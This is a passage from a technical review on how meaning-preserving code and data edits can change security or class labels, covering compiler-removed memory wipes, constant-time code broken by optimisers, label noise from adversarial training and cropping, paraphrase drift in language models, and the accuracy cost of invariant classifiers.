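Removing a wipe doesn't change a program's output, so ordinary tests that compare outputs would miss all 51 removals. Yang and colleagues found that the only reliable check was to inspect the compiled program by hand. They also built a version of Clang that keeps any write resembling a wipe, and standard test programs compiled with it ran within 1% of their usual speed.

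### Code that must take the same time for every secret

An attacker can also learn a secret from how long a program runs. Suppose an encryption routine must choose between two numbers, a and b, according to one secret bit of a key. With an ordinary if-else statement, the processor executes different instructions depending on the bit, and someone who can measure the difference may recover it. Developers of cryptographic software therefore write "constant-time" code, which avoids branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets. A constant-time choice might look like this:

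```c
uint32_t choose(uint32_t a, uint32_t b, uint32_t bit) {
    uint32_t mask = 0 - bit;
    return (a & mask) | (b & ~mask);
}
```

If the bit is 1, subtracting it from 0 wraps around to a mask of 32 ones. A bitwise AND with this mask leaves a unchanged, while a bitwise AND of b with the inverted mask gives 0, so the function returns a. If the bit is 0, the mask is all zeros and the function returns b. The source code specifies the same operations in both cases.

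But the formula is equivalent to an if-else statement, and some compilers can detect this. LLVM, the compiler toolkit that Clang is built on, has an optimisation step that replaces such masks with an internal "select" instruction. For some processors, LLVM then turns the select into a branch, which removes the precaution even though the function still returns the right number.

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM and up to seven optimisation levels. They then ran the encryption routines in an emulator and recorded the instructions executed and the memory addresses used. Only the key changed between runs, so any difference between the records had to come from the key.

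They obtained 5,716 compiled programs, or binaries. After they filtered out leaks already present in the source code, in 429 binaries (7.5%) a secret affected which instructions ran, and in 368 (6.4%) a secret affected which memory addresses the program used. Some binaries may have had both problems, so the share with at least one is between 7.5% and 13.9%. The problems occurred in five of the eight libraries, including HACL\*, whose source code had been formally proved free of such leaks.

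These percentages don't show how much software in use is affected. The sample gave weight to rarer processors such as MIPS and RISC-V, where the problems were more common, and not every dependence on a secret is exploitable. But the researchers compared only eight runs of each routine, so they may have missed leaks that appear with other keys.

Newer compilers seemed to cause more problems than older ones. Schneider and colleagues noticed a jump at LLVM 12, which began to simplify masks more aggressively. Updating the compiler can therefore change a library's security even if the source code stays the same.

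*Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (2025) also found that compilers only sometimes produce a constant-time binary from source code that appears to be constant-time. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) presents one remedy, an instruction that requires LLVM's optimiser to keep an operation constant-time through every stage of compilation. But Pornin (2025) argues in *Constant-Time Code* that constant-time coding is already infeasible in full generality or soon will be.

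### What the attacker can observe

The password and timing examples have the same explanation. Whether two programs are equivalent depends on what an observer can see, as D'Silva and colleagues illustrate with two short programs. One sets x = 5 and y = x + 1, and the other sets x = 3 and y = x + 3. Both end with y = 6, so someone who sees only the final value of y can't tell them apart, but someone who also sees x can.

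They define a function obs that maps each run of a program to the record of what a particular observer sees. Two programs are equivalent for that observer if each can produce every record that the other can. The login function is equivalent to the version without the wipe for an observer who sees only outputs, but not for one who can also read memory after the function returns, because one version leaves zeros there and the other leaves the password. The masked and branching versions of the choice differ only for an observer who can detect which instructions ran.

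A rewrite preserves the security label if the two versions are equivalent for the attacker the label is about, not just for an ordinary user. Both versions then give the same guarantees, though this doesn't prove that either is secure.

Checking that a rewrite introduces no new leak can be much harder than checking that it preserves outputs. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) show that an efficient procedure can decide whether the removal of dead stores is correct, but whether the removal has introduced a new leak is undecidable in general. Even for programs with a finite number of states, the leak question is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For several other compiler transformations, they prove that a correct rewrite is also secure.

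### Compiler errors and permitted optimisations

Compilers also make mistakes. If one makes a program give wrong results, the rewrite did not preserve behaviour, so any security hole it opened is not evidence about rewrites that do. Collections of security bugs caused by compilers don't always separate these cases from those where the compiler preserved behaviour.

Some cases fall in between, because the C standard leaves certain operations undefined. One is "signed overflow", when a calculation exceeds the largest value that a signed integer can hold. Compilers may assume that this never happens. A developer might try to detect it with the test

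if (x + 10 < x)

because on many machines a sum that is too large wraps around to a negative number. But if overflow never happens, the test can never succeed, so the compiler may delete it. By the standard's rules, this preserves the program's behaviour, since the standard requires nothing in particular when overflow occurs. A developer who ran both versions with a very large x could see them behave differently.

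In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied only bugs in which the compiler had broken no rule of the language. They collected 122 such bugs from 4,827 bug reports and software patches. In 95 of these, the compiler had relied on an assumption that the developer's code violated, most often that undefined behaviour never occurs. In the other 27, the program lost a property that the language does not define, such as how long a secret stays in memory.

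Pradhan, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *CISB-Bench*, use a broader definition. They collected 429 short C programs (unrelated to the 429 binaries above) from public reports of problems with GCC and LLVM. They counted a program as a compiler-introduced security bug if the compiler caused or enabled the failure, if this changed the program's behaviour or a protection the developer had requested, and if the change mattered for security. The final labels put 280 programs in this class and 149 outside it.

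Two reviewers had first labelled every program independently, using written criteria and evidence from the compiler. They agreed on 86.0% of the programs, and a doctoral researcher then settled the 60 disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when reviewers always agree, was 0.662. Together, the two figures imply that the reviewers would have agreed on about 59% by chance. A program's security label can evidently be open to dispute even when its meaning is exactly defined.

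Pradhan and colleagues sort the 280 bugs by mechanism, which allows a rough comparison with the other collection, but they don't count how many were plain compiler errors.

| What the compiler did | Allowed by the C standard? | Xu and colleagues | CISB-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a property the standard doesn't cover, such as a wipe | Yes | 27 | About 8 |
| Relied on an assumption, such as no undefined behaviour | Yes | 95 | About 25 |
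| Produced wrong code or left out a requested protection | No | Excluded | Most of the other 247 |

In one CISB-Bench example of the last kind, a developer had turned on Clang's check for reads past the end of an array. Clang added the check when the program read an element directly. It omitted the check when the program took the same element's address and then read from that address, which is an error by the compiler's own standard.

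The split is only approximate, because a bug's mechanism doesn't always show whether the compiler broke a rule, and the reviewers chose the same mechanism or reason for only 58.7% of the programs. But it suggests that only around one in eight of the 280 bugs involved a permitted rewrite. CISB-Bench is therefore mostly evidence that compilers fail to preserve behaviour. The cases collected by Xu and colleagues, the lost wipes and the timing leaks are much better evidence that preserving behaviour is not enough to keep a program secure. We can't use any of these collections to estimate how common such bugs are. Pradhan and colleagues, for instance, started from 35,711 reports and kept only programs that passed two automatic screens for likely security problems.

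### When vulnerable code stays vulnerable

Compiler optimisations matter to a classifier that reads source code, because a small edit to the source can determine what the compiler does with it.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a developer repaired the Linux kernel's random number generator by replacing a call to memset with a call to memzero_explicit. Both functions overwrite the same bytes with zeros, so the repair did not change the program's output. It was meant to stop the compiler, GCC, from removing the wipe. A classifier that ignores the difference between the two calls must mislabel either the vulnerable version or the repaired one.

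Schneider and colleagues changed the label in the other direction. A widely copied routine that used masks had survived every compiler they tested. When they made innocent-looking changes to similar code, such as moving the masking step into its own function, compilers again produced binaries that depended on the secret. Moving statements into a new function is one of the 94 transformations that Hort and colleagues found in the literature.

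The reverse edit is function inlining, which Wang and colleagues rejected because it can break other files. D'Silva and colleagues point out that inlining can be dangerous even when it breaks nothing. If a short function that handles a password is inlined into a long-running one, the memory that holds the password may stay in use for as long as the longer function runs.

Undefined behaviour means that a correct rewrite can also change the security label for more ordinary bugs. If a C function writes past the end of an array when its input is too long, the C standard doesn't define what happens, so a correct rewrite only has to match the original on inputs that fit. Adding a length check is therefore a correct rewrite, and it removes the vulnerability. Deleting the check from the repaired function would not be correct, because that function has a defined response to long inputs. Comparing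 the two versions on test inputs could miss the change in either direction, because an ordinary test set may not contain the long inputs an attacker would choose.

Many simple edits do keep the security label. Renaming a local variable, adding a comment or changing the spacing normally leaves the compiled program unchanged. If two versions compile to identical machine code, an attacker who can observe only the running program can't tell them apart, and any vulnerability in one is also in the other. A practical test is to compile both versions with the compiler and options the project uses, and compare the results. The test is stricter than necessary, because two different binaries can be equally secure, but it avoids guessing which inputs an attacker might try. It applies only to labels about what the program does, and not, for example, to labels that name its author.

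Lost wipes and timing leaks are probably rare in a general collection of functions such as Devign, because most code doesn't handle passwords or keys, though nobody appears to have counted them. Treating equivalent code as equally secure is much riskier in cryptographic software, where developers write code in particular ways to control what the compiler does.

### A function's label depends on its callers

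An edit that changes nothing an attacker can observe can preserve the correct label only if the code has one. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning and found that 88% had classifiers judge single functions. But for more than 90% of the functions in the most popular datasets, deciding whether the function is vulnerable requires seeing more of the program.

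One function in these datasets divides the size of its input by a number called num_splits. The program crashes if a caller passes zero for num_splits, but the division is harmless if every caller rules out zero first. The function's code doesn't show which is the case, so the same function could be vulnerable in one program and safe in another.

A function in a particular program has a true label, but its text alone has only a most likely label, much like the features that a detector records identically for zip tools and ransomware. Rewriting the dividing function without changing its behaviour keeps its true label as long as its callers stay the same. But if a developer adds a caller that passes zero, the label changes without any edit to the function.

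A rewrite can also preserve the behaviour of the whole program while changing that of a single function. Suppose the dividing function checks for zero itself, and a developer moves the check into all its callers. The program is as safe as before, but the function no longer contains the check. A classifier given only that function might reasonably change its answer, even though the true label has stayed the same.

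Existing detectors may therefore score highly for reasons other than finding flaws. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, with no information about how the words fit together, and it did about as well as the best detectors. At least in these datasets, some words must be more common in vulnerable functions than in safe ones. Like the zip makers' marker, these words are evidence about the label but aren't part of what makes it true.

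That would help explain the results Hort and colleagues got with the 16 transformations they had accepted. The rewrites changed two detectors' answers in 49% of cases. Taking a majority vote of the better detector's answers across the versions of each function lowered its accuracy from 64.7% to about 51%, below the roughly 54% it would have scored by always answering "not vulnerable".

Detectors also fail to change their answer when the label changes. Risse and Böhme collected 26,200 functions, half of them vulnerable and half the repaired versions of the same functions. Six leading detectors, trained in the usual way, did worse on average than random guessing. A detector that gives the same answer before and after a repair is wrong about one of the two versions, much like the digit classifier that still outputs 8 after someone has turned the 8 into a 3.

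Risse and Böhme also trained detectors on rewritten functions. This recovered about two thirds of the performance lost to rewriting when the test functions were transformed in the same way, but did not help when they were transformed differently. The detectors had learned to handle particular rewrites rather than to recognise vulnerabilities however the code was written.

Other methods of program analysis state the missing context as a precondition, which is a requirement that a function's callers must meet. For the dividing function, the precondition is that num_splits is not zero. The statement "crashes if num_splits is zero" is true of the function whoever calls it, and it remains true under any rewrite that preserves the function's response to every input, including zero. Deciding whether the program is vulnerable is a separate step that requires checking the callers.

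## How do these edits put wrong labels into training, and what happens where classes are hard to tell apart?

Data augmentation and adversarial training give each edited example the same label as its original, so any edit that changes the true label puts a wrong label into the training set, even if people labelled all the originals correctly.

Suppose a developer has 100 handwritten 6s and 100 handwritten 9s, all correctly labelled, and adds an upside-down copy of each. All 200 copies have the wrong label, since a turned 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6. Of the 200 images that now look like a 6, half are labelled 6 and half are labelled 9. The learning algorithm can't tell the two halves apart, so the classifier can only guess.

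A smaller number of wrong labels can be harmless. If the developer turns only 25 images of each digit, 100 of the 125 images that look like a 6 still have the right label. A classifier that learns the most common label for each shape would make no mistakes. One flexible enough to memorise individual images might memorise the 25 errors too. But if the labels for some shape were already almost evenly split, a few wrong ones could change which label was most common.

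### Label noise in adversarial training

At the usual budgets, adversarial training seldom turns a photograph into a clear picture of something else. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that it still produces wrong labels, because an edit can make an image less clear. They describe each image by its true label distribution, the probability that each class is the right label for an image that looks like it. One can think of this as the share of careful judges who would choose each class.

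To compare the distributions of an image x and its edited version x′, they use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences over all classes j:

TV = ½ · Σ |P(j | x) − P(j | x′)|

If an edit takes an image from 90% cat and 10% dog to 70% cat and 30% dog, the distance between the old and new label probabilities is ½ · (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Edited images inherit their old labels, so in a large set of such images, 90% would be labeled "cat" when only 70% should be, and at least 20% of the labels must be wrong. Dong and colleagues prove that the share of wrong labels is at least the average distance, minus a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. For 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, that error is about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

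They then prove that the distance can't be zero under certain conditions. Suppose an attacker knows the true distribution and moves the image by a distance ε in the direction that lowers the probability p of its original class fastest. Then

TV ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − p) · (m/L) − (ε²/4) · M,

where L limits how steeply that probability can change near the image, and m and M are the smallest and largest rates at which the slope itself changes.

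For small edits the first term dominates, so the guaranteed amount of noise grows with the size of the edit. The factor 1 − p makes this guaranteed amount larger for images that were already unclear and reduces it to zero for images with p = 1. For large edits the subtracted term dominates and the guarantee weakens, though the actual noise may not fall. Nobody knows L, m and M for real photographs, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but not the percentage of wrong labels at a given budget. The guarantee is even weaker for attacks based on an ordinary trained network.

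Whether this counts as noise depends on what determines the true label. If every judge saw a cat before the edit and 90% do afterwards, Dong and colleagues count 10% noise, even though the most common answer is unchanged. Someone who thinks a blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat would count no noise.

### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often rises for a while and then falls, although the network keeps improving on its training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting. In one experiment by Dong and colleagues, the robust accuracy of a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 47.35% but fell to 41.42% by the end of 160 passes through the data. The network's accuracy on unedited images rose from 82.67% to 84.91% over the same period.

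Their explanation is that wrong labels make a classifier depend more on the accidents of its training set, and so make overfitting worse. Several experiments fit this account:

- They edited 5,000 images once, using an attack with a budget of 16/255, and then trained a network on them in the ordinary way with inherited labels. The network overfitted clearly, while one trained on the unedited images did not.
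- Random noise caused no overfitting even at 80/255. It makes images harder to classify but doesn't push them towards another class.
- In adversarial training, the overfitting disappeared at small budgets. At 8/255, it also disappeared when they kept only the images that other networks classified most confidently, as the factor 1 − p would suggest.
- When many training labels are wrong, the test error in ordinary training can fall, rise and then fall again. They found the same second fall in adversarial training, after about 1,000 passes through the data.

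This evidence is indirect because it comes from training curves, not from people looking at the edited images. A network might also overfit to patterns that are specific to the attack and absent from random noise. People did reject some inherited labels at 8/255 in the invalid CIFAR-10 test images described earlier, but those images came from attacks on a different and much stronger network.

Dong and colleagues also tried to correct the labels. They first trained a network by ordinary adversarial training and took its probabilities for each edited image as an estimate of the true distribution. They then trained a second network on the mixture

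λ · (the first network's probabilities) + (1 − λ) · (the inherited label).

A second setting, the temperature, controls how even the first network's probabilities are before the mixing. The method sets both values automatically, and for CIFAR-10 λ was 0.8. With that λ, if an image has the inherited label "cat" and adjusted probabilities of 60% cat and 40% dog, its new label is 68% cat and 32% dog.

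| Dataset | Inherited labels: best | Inherited labels: end | Corrected labels: best | Corrected labels: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

*Robust accuracy at its best point and at the end of training, according to Dong and colleagues*

The correction almost eliminated the decline. A developer can also avoid the decline by stopping training at the best point, so it is fairer to compare the two "best" columns, where the gain is 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

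Training one network on another's probabilities often helps for other reasons, so the gain alone doesn't confirm that label noise was the problem. The difference between settings is stronger evidence, since fixed settings from earlier work left a decline of 2.43 points on CIFAR-10, while settings chosen to bring the labels closer to the true distribution left a decline of 0.25. All these scores still use inherited labels for the edited test images, which are the same kind of label the correction replaces.

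### Crops that cut out the object

Ordinary augmentation can produce harmful edits even though it doesn't search for them. The most common augmentation for photographs, random resized cropping, cuts out a rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture and enlarges it. The smallest crops are just over a quarter as wide as the original, so they can easily miss the labeled object.

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a crop that shows only the wheel of a car. The crop keeps the label "car", but ImageNet also has a class for wheels. Ratner and colleagues could assume that edits almost never turn one class into another because they were looking at CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are very different. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of which are parts of objects in other classes, so a crop can change the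 correct label quite easily.

Some classes survive small crops much better than others. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) tested six trained networks on crops of different sizes. On average, accuracy fell once a crop kept less than about 30% of the photograph. For some classes, 8% of the photograph was enough to maintain accuracy, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. If the share kept is chosen uniformly between 8% and 100%, about 46% of crops keep less than half of the photograph. These thresholds come from networks, so they are only a rough guide to what people could recognise.

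When Balestriero and colleagues trained networks with smaller and smaller crops, average accuracy rose but some classes did much worse. Accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The harm also carried over to other tasks. They took networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on iNaturalist, a collection of images of 10,000 species. For one species, accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet training had included small crops.

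The results of Kirichenko and colleagues show how the average can hide such losses.

| Smallest crop allowed in training | All 1,000 classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the photograph | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| 8% of the photograph | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |

*Accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet*

The 50 harmed classes lost 5.2 points of accuracy, but they make up only a twentieth of the dataset, so this lowered the average by less than 0.3 points. A developer who chooses the crop size by average accuracy would pick 8%.

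Some of this harm came from the test labels, because many ImageNet photographs fit more than one class but have only one official label. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the networks with newer labels, for which people had checked every plausible class for each test image. The 50 classes then lost about 1 point instead of 5, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. With the newer labels, networks recognized barn spiders best when training used the smallest crops, so the best-known example of harm mostly disappears.

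They also looked at which classes the networks confused as the crops got smaller. Leaving out animals, whose labels are less reliable, they sorted the confusions on the worst-affected classes into four types:

- 53% were between similar kinds of object, such as a frying pan and a wok.
- 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard.
- 16% were between classes with almost the same meaning, such as "monitor" and "screen".
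- 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

Cropping adds to the confusion between academic gowns and mortarboards. A crop from a photograph labelled "academic gown" may contain only the mortarboard, and a network trained on such crops tends to classify a mortarboard alone as "academic gown".

### Is the harm really due to wrong labels?

Balestriero and colleagues tried not cropping the classes that cropping harms, but those classes did no better. They suggested that cropping most of the data affects the whole network, including its predictions for the uncropped classes.

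Kirichenko and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. If crops of cars teach a network to call wheels "car", the wrong labels are in the car class, so leaving images of wheels uncropped doesn't remove them. When they repeated the earlier remedy, accuracy on the 50 harmed classes fell from 53.93% to 43.02%. They then used milder cropping for 50 classes that the networks had begun to predict too often, such as "car" in this example. Accuracy on the harmed classes rose to 56.34%, and average accuracy across all classes barely changed, at 76.68%.

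The remedy worked only when it changed the classes that supplied the wrong labels, which is good evidence that those labels cause part of the harm. But the remedy recovered less than half of the 5.2 points. Balestriero and colleagues also found that weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small, lowered accuracy on some classes. Wrong labels can't explain this result, because weight decay changes no images or labels. By their statistical test, weight decay failed to raise accuracy for 30.3% of ImageNet classes in ResNet-50, compared with 4.5% for cropping. So a method that improves average accuracy can hurt particular classes even when every label is right.

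Kirichenko and colleagues also found confusions similar to those from cropping when they altered colours or blended images. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines blending in more detail, and *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that reduced the differences between classes on five datasets.

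### When informed judges disagree

ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and 87% of the images that fit one also fit the other. As crops got smaller, networks predicted "sunglasses" more often and "sunglass" less often for images of both classes. Measured against the official labels, accuracy fell for "sunglass" and rose for "sunglasses", though few people could tell which predictions were wrong.

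Disagreement between annotators often comes from carelessness, but careful, well-informed annotators can also disagree. In 2022 the language researcher Barbara Plank proposed calling this second kind of disagreement "human label variation". Where human judgement determines the true label, an input on which careful annotators disagree has a distribution of labels rather than a single label.

Suppose 55 of 100 readers call a review positive and 45 call it negative. An editor replaces one word, and the vote becomes 45 to 55. The majority label flips, although as few as ten readers changed their minds. Another edit moves a clearer review from 95 positive votes to 60. At least 35 readers changed their minds, but the majority label stays positive. A check that compares majority labels would reject the first edit and accept the second, even though the second shifted the votes more, with a total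 variation distance of 0.35 compared with 0.10 for the first.

Small panels make the problem worse. If 55% of all readers find a review positive, a random panel of five will have a positive majority about 59% of the time, and two separate panels will disagree about the same unedited review in 48% of cases. If the second panel reads an edited version that 45% of readers find positive, the two panels will disagree in 52% of cases. A study that counted changed majorities would therefore find almost the same rate whether or not anyone had edited the text. For a review that 95% of readers find positive, two panels of five would disagree in only about 0.2% of cases.

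The human ratings of attacked texts discussed earlier came from panels of this size, which is another reason to have a fresh panel rate the originals.

### Chains of small edits

The changes considered so far each came from a single edit, but small changes can add up. If 90% of readers agree on a text's label and each edit lowers that share by four percentage points, agreement falls to 50% after ten edits and to 46% after eleven, which leaves the original label in the minority.

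A tester who compares each version only with the one before would probably miss this. Even with 100 judges per version, chance alone often produces a difference of four points, so every edit would seem to keep the label, like each five-degree turn of the 6. But the tester can only establish that each edit leaves the label nearly the same, and small changes can add up to a different label over many edits.

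The ancient paradox of the heap, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, has the same form:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap.
2. If some number of grains makes a heap, so does one grain fewer.
3. Therefore a single grain makes a heap.

Each use of the second premise seems safe, but 9,999 uses lead to an absurd conclusion. Some philosophers reply that there is a sharp limit, but nobody can know where it is. Others say that being a heap is a matter of degree, so each removal makes "this is a heap" slightly less true. Majority labels do have a sharp limit, at the tenth edit in this example, but only because of the rule for counting votes.

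The assumption that a single edit leaves the label unchanged corresponds to the second premise. An invariant classifier must give the original and the eleventh version the same label, so a defence that allows unlimited edits leads to the absurd conclusion whenever a series of allowed edits can turn an example of one class into an example of another.

Even a defence that covers only a single edit can force wrong labels if it applies to every possible input. If no single edit can change the classifier's answer, no chain of edits can either, so both ends of a chain get the same label even when their correct labels differ. To label both ends correctly, the classifier has to change its answer somewhere along the chain, and the inputs on either side of that change can't be robust. Adversarial training avoids this contradiction because it asks for a constant answer only around the training examples.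 The answer can still change between those regions, as long as no chain of allowed edits within them connects examples of different classes.

How quickly agreement falls also depends on whether the edits push in the same direction. If each of ten edits is equally likely to add or remove four points, their effects partly cancel, and the typical change is √10 × 4, or about 13 points. An attacker who picks each edit for its direction, or an automatic rewriter with a consistent bias, can produce the full 40-point change.

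### What happens under repeated paraphrase

Language models make it easy to run such chains in practice. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news story, translated through Thai, was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a passing car. By round 10 a bus had received the fine, by round 50 the bus was receiving compensation, and by round 100 a small car was receiving it. If the task is to decide whether a story reports a punishment, the correct label changed between rounds 10 and 50.

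They measured the drift by splitting each new version into single factual statements and having another language model check these against the original. The text lost facts fastest when each round went through four languages, with one of two models chosen at random for every translation. After ten of these rounds, or fifty translations, only 5.4% of the statements still agreed with the original. Translating only into French and back lost facts far more slowly. Paraphrasing within English, with an instruction to preserve the full meaning, also lost facts steadily, and the loss had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

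The loss of facts depended heavily on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. With almost no randomness, translations through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. At the highest temperature, they kept losing facts throughout. The models were small by the standards of 2025, and larger ones might preserve more.

In other experiments, paraphrase chains stopped drifting. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-4o paraphrase texts 15 times in a row. The chains soon began to alternate between two versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means an exact repeat, the average resemblance was 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B. Switching between models or instructions didn't break the pattern. The chains may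 have settled partly because the researchers always passed on the most probable of ten candidates, which removes much of the randomness that drives drift.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, compared the two conditions over 50 rounds, starting from single sentences. A model that always chose the most probable next word usually ended up repeating a short cycle of sentences, while one that chose with some randomness kept producing new sentences for much longer. Longer starting sentences generally led to more variety.

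Repeated rewrites can settle into stable wording without keeping the original label. In one example from Geng and colleagues, Qwen alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", so the original kept coming back. Given the same sentence, Llama moved at once to versions in which a story "commences" and a narrative "begins", and it stayed with those, dropping "we" from the first round onwards. If the task were to recognise first-person text, the first rewrite would have changed the label, and the stability of the next 49 would not reveal the change. In the study by Wang, Li and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased a text that described senators "steamrolling" the opposition. The later versions settled on milder words such as "dominating", which could matter to a classifier of tone.

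All these studies measured wording or facts. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, came closer to measuring labels, by using automatic classifiers to track toxicity and positivity over 50 rounds. They ran chains from 20 starting texts with several models and asked how well a property of the first text predicted the same property of the last:

final value = I + s · starting value.

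The texts keep their differences if s is 1 and all end up at the same level, wherever they started, if s is 0. Perez and colleagues found that chains pulled toxicity towards a common level more strongly than they pulled length. The pull was weaker when the model was told to rephrase a text without changing its meaning than when it had more freedom.

This kind of drift is worse for training data than random drift, because the errors don't cancel. In the extreme case, where s is 0, an abusive comment and a friendly one end up equally toxic. A developer who copied the original labels to the final versions would then mislabel every text from one of the two classes.

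## How much accuracy must a classifier give up to treat all variants alike?

A classifier that gives one answer to all the variants of an input will get some of them wrong whenever the variants belong to more than one class. More data or computing power can't remove these errors, because they come from requiring a single answer. Wang and colleagues worked out the highest accuracy that such a classifier can reach.

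### Inputs as points, edits as arrows

We can draw every possible input as a point, with an arrow from x to z whenever an edit in the transformation set turns x into z. Two points belong to the same connected group if a path of arrows links them, regardless of which way the arrows point.

A fully invariant classifier never changes its answer along an arrow, so it must give one answer to the whole group.

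The classifier does best if it picks, for each group, the label that is right most often there. Let μ(x) be the probability that a random input has the form x, and Pr(y = l | x) the probability that an input with this form has the label l. The best accuracy is then

the sum over all groups C of max over labels l of Σ μ(x) · Pr(y = l | x),

where Σ adds up the points x in C. (The paper's definition has y ≠ l at this point, which is a slip.) Without the demand for invariance, a classifier could choose the best label for each point separately. The difference between the two accuracies is the price of invariance.

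The formula also shows why adding an edit can never raise the best accuracy. If the new arrow lies within a group, nothing changes. Suppose instead that it joins two groups, A and B. Let a(l) and b(l) be the shares of all inputs that the classifier gets right in A and in B by answering l. Before the edit, it could score

max a(l) + max b(l),

with a different label in each group. Afterwards it has to use the same label in both, and scores

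max [a(l) + b(l)].

For any label l, a(l) is at most the largest a, and b(l) is at most the largest b. The second figure therefore can't exceed the first, and it equals the first only if one label is best in both groups.

Requiring a classifier to give the same answer before and after an edit can reduce accuracy for two edits together even when it doesn't for either edit alone. Suppose one edit turns ransomware into a form m that never occurs in the data, and another turns m into the form of a harmless program. With only one of these edits, the classifier loses no accuracy because m never occurs. With both, it must give the ransomware and the harmless program the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong.

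### The price with and without an attacker

Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 programs have the form x and 40 have the form z, and that edits can turn either form into the other. Of the 60 programs with form x, 54 (90%) are ransomware, and of the 40 with form z, 38 (95%) are harmless.

| Answers | Right for form x | Right for form z | Share of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ransomware" for x, "harmless" for z | 54 of 60 | 38 of 40 | 0.092 |
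| "Ransomware" for both | 54 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 0.056 |
| "Harmless" for both | 6 of 60 | 38 of 40 | 0.044 |

If the classifier must give both forms the same label, the best choice is "ransomware", which contributes 0.056 to overall accuracy, compared with 0.092 when the forms can be labelled separately. Invariance therefore lowers overall accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, although the two forms make up only a tenth of all programs.

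Suppose an attacker can convert any program between the two forms. Robust accuracy counts a program only if the classifier labels it correctly in both forms. If the classifier gives the two forms different answers, one is always wrong, so its robust accuracy on the pair is zero. If it gives them the same answer, it still scores 0.056, because it correctly labels the same 56 ransomware programs in both forms.

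Real attacks usually fall between these extremes. The makers of zip tools, for instance, have no reason to disguise their products as ransomware. If only ransomware authors make edits, and a share α of the 54 ransomware programs in form x switch to z, a classifier with separate answers for x and z labels 92 − 54α of the 100 programs correctly. When fewer than two thirds of those 54 programs switch, this is more than the 56 that a classifier with one answer for both forms gets right, even though the classifier with separate answers has a robust accuracy of zero.

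A gain in robust accuracy is real only if the edits keep the true label. Disguised ransomware is still ransomware, so a detector that recognises it in either form gives better protection. In a collection where half the images are 6s, half are 9s, and a half-turn makes each 6 identical to one of the 9s, treating the two alike lowers accuracy on unedited images from 100% to 50%. Robust accuracy, as usually measured, rises from 0% to 50%, but only because the original label is still counted as correct after the turn. A turned 6 is a 9, so a classifier that gives the two separate answers was already right about every turned image, and treating them alike gains nothing.

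### Edits that only go one way

The group formula doesn't account for the direction of the arrows, so full invariance can be a bad choice even when every input is under attack. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker can turn the form x into z₁ or z₂ but can't turn either back. x makes up 2% of inputs, and z₁ and z₂ make up 49% each.

If each form has its own label, a fully invariant classifier is right for at most 49% of inputs. (If x shared a label with z₁ or z₂, the figure would be 51%.) A classifier that gives z₁ and z₂ their own labels is right for 98%, whatever the attacker does, because no edit can change either of them into another form. It gets only the inputs that start as x wrong.

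Adding code is often a one-way edit. A malware author can add calls to functions that the program doesn't need, but can't remove the calls the attack depends on. *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, the 2022 conference version of the work by Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, therefore groups two inputs only if each can be edited into the other.

They prove that giving one answer to each of these smaller groups doesn't reduce robust accuracy. Suppose that x and z can each become the other, but a classifier gives them different answers. An attacker who can turn some input into x can also turn it into z. One of the two answers is wrong for that input, so the attacker can already make the classifier get it wrong. Changing the answer for z to match the answer for x therefore can't reduce robust accuracy. Repeating this step gives a classifier that has one answer per group and is at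 least as robust as the original. It may be less accurate on unedited inputs, as in the ransomware example.

### Disguising a programmer's style

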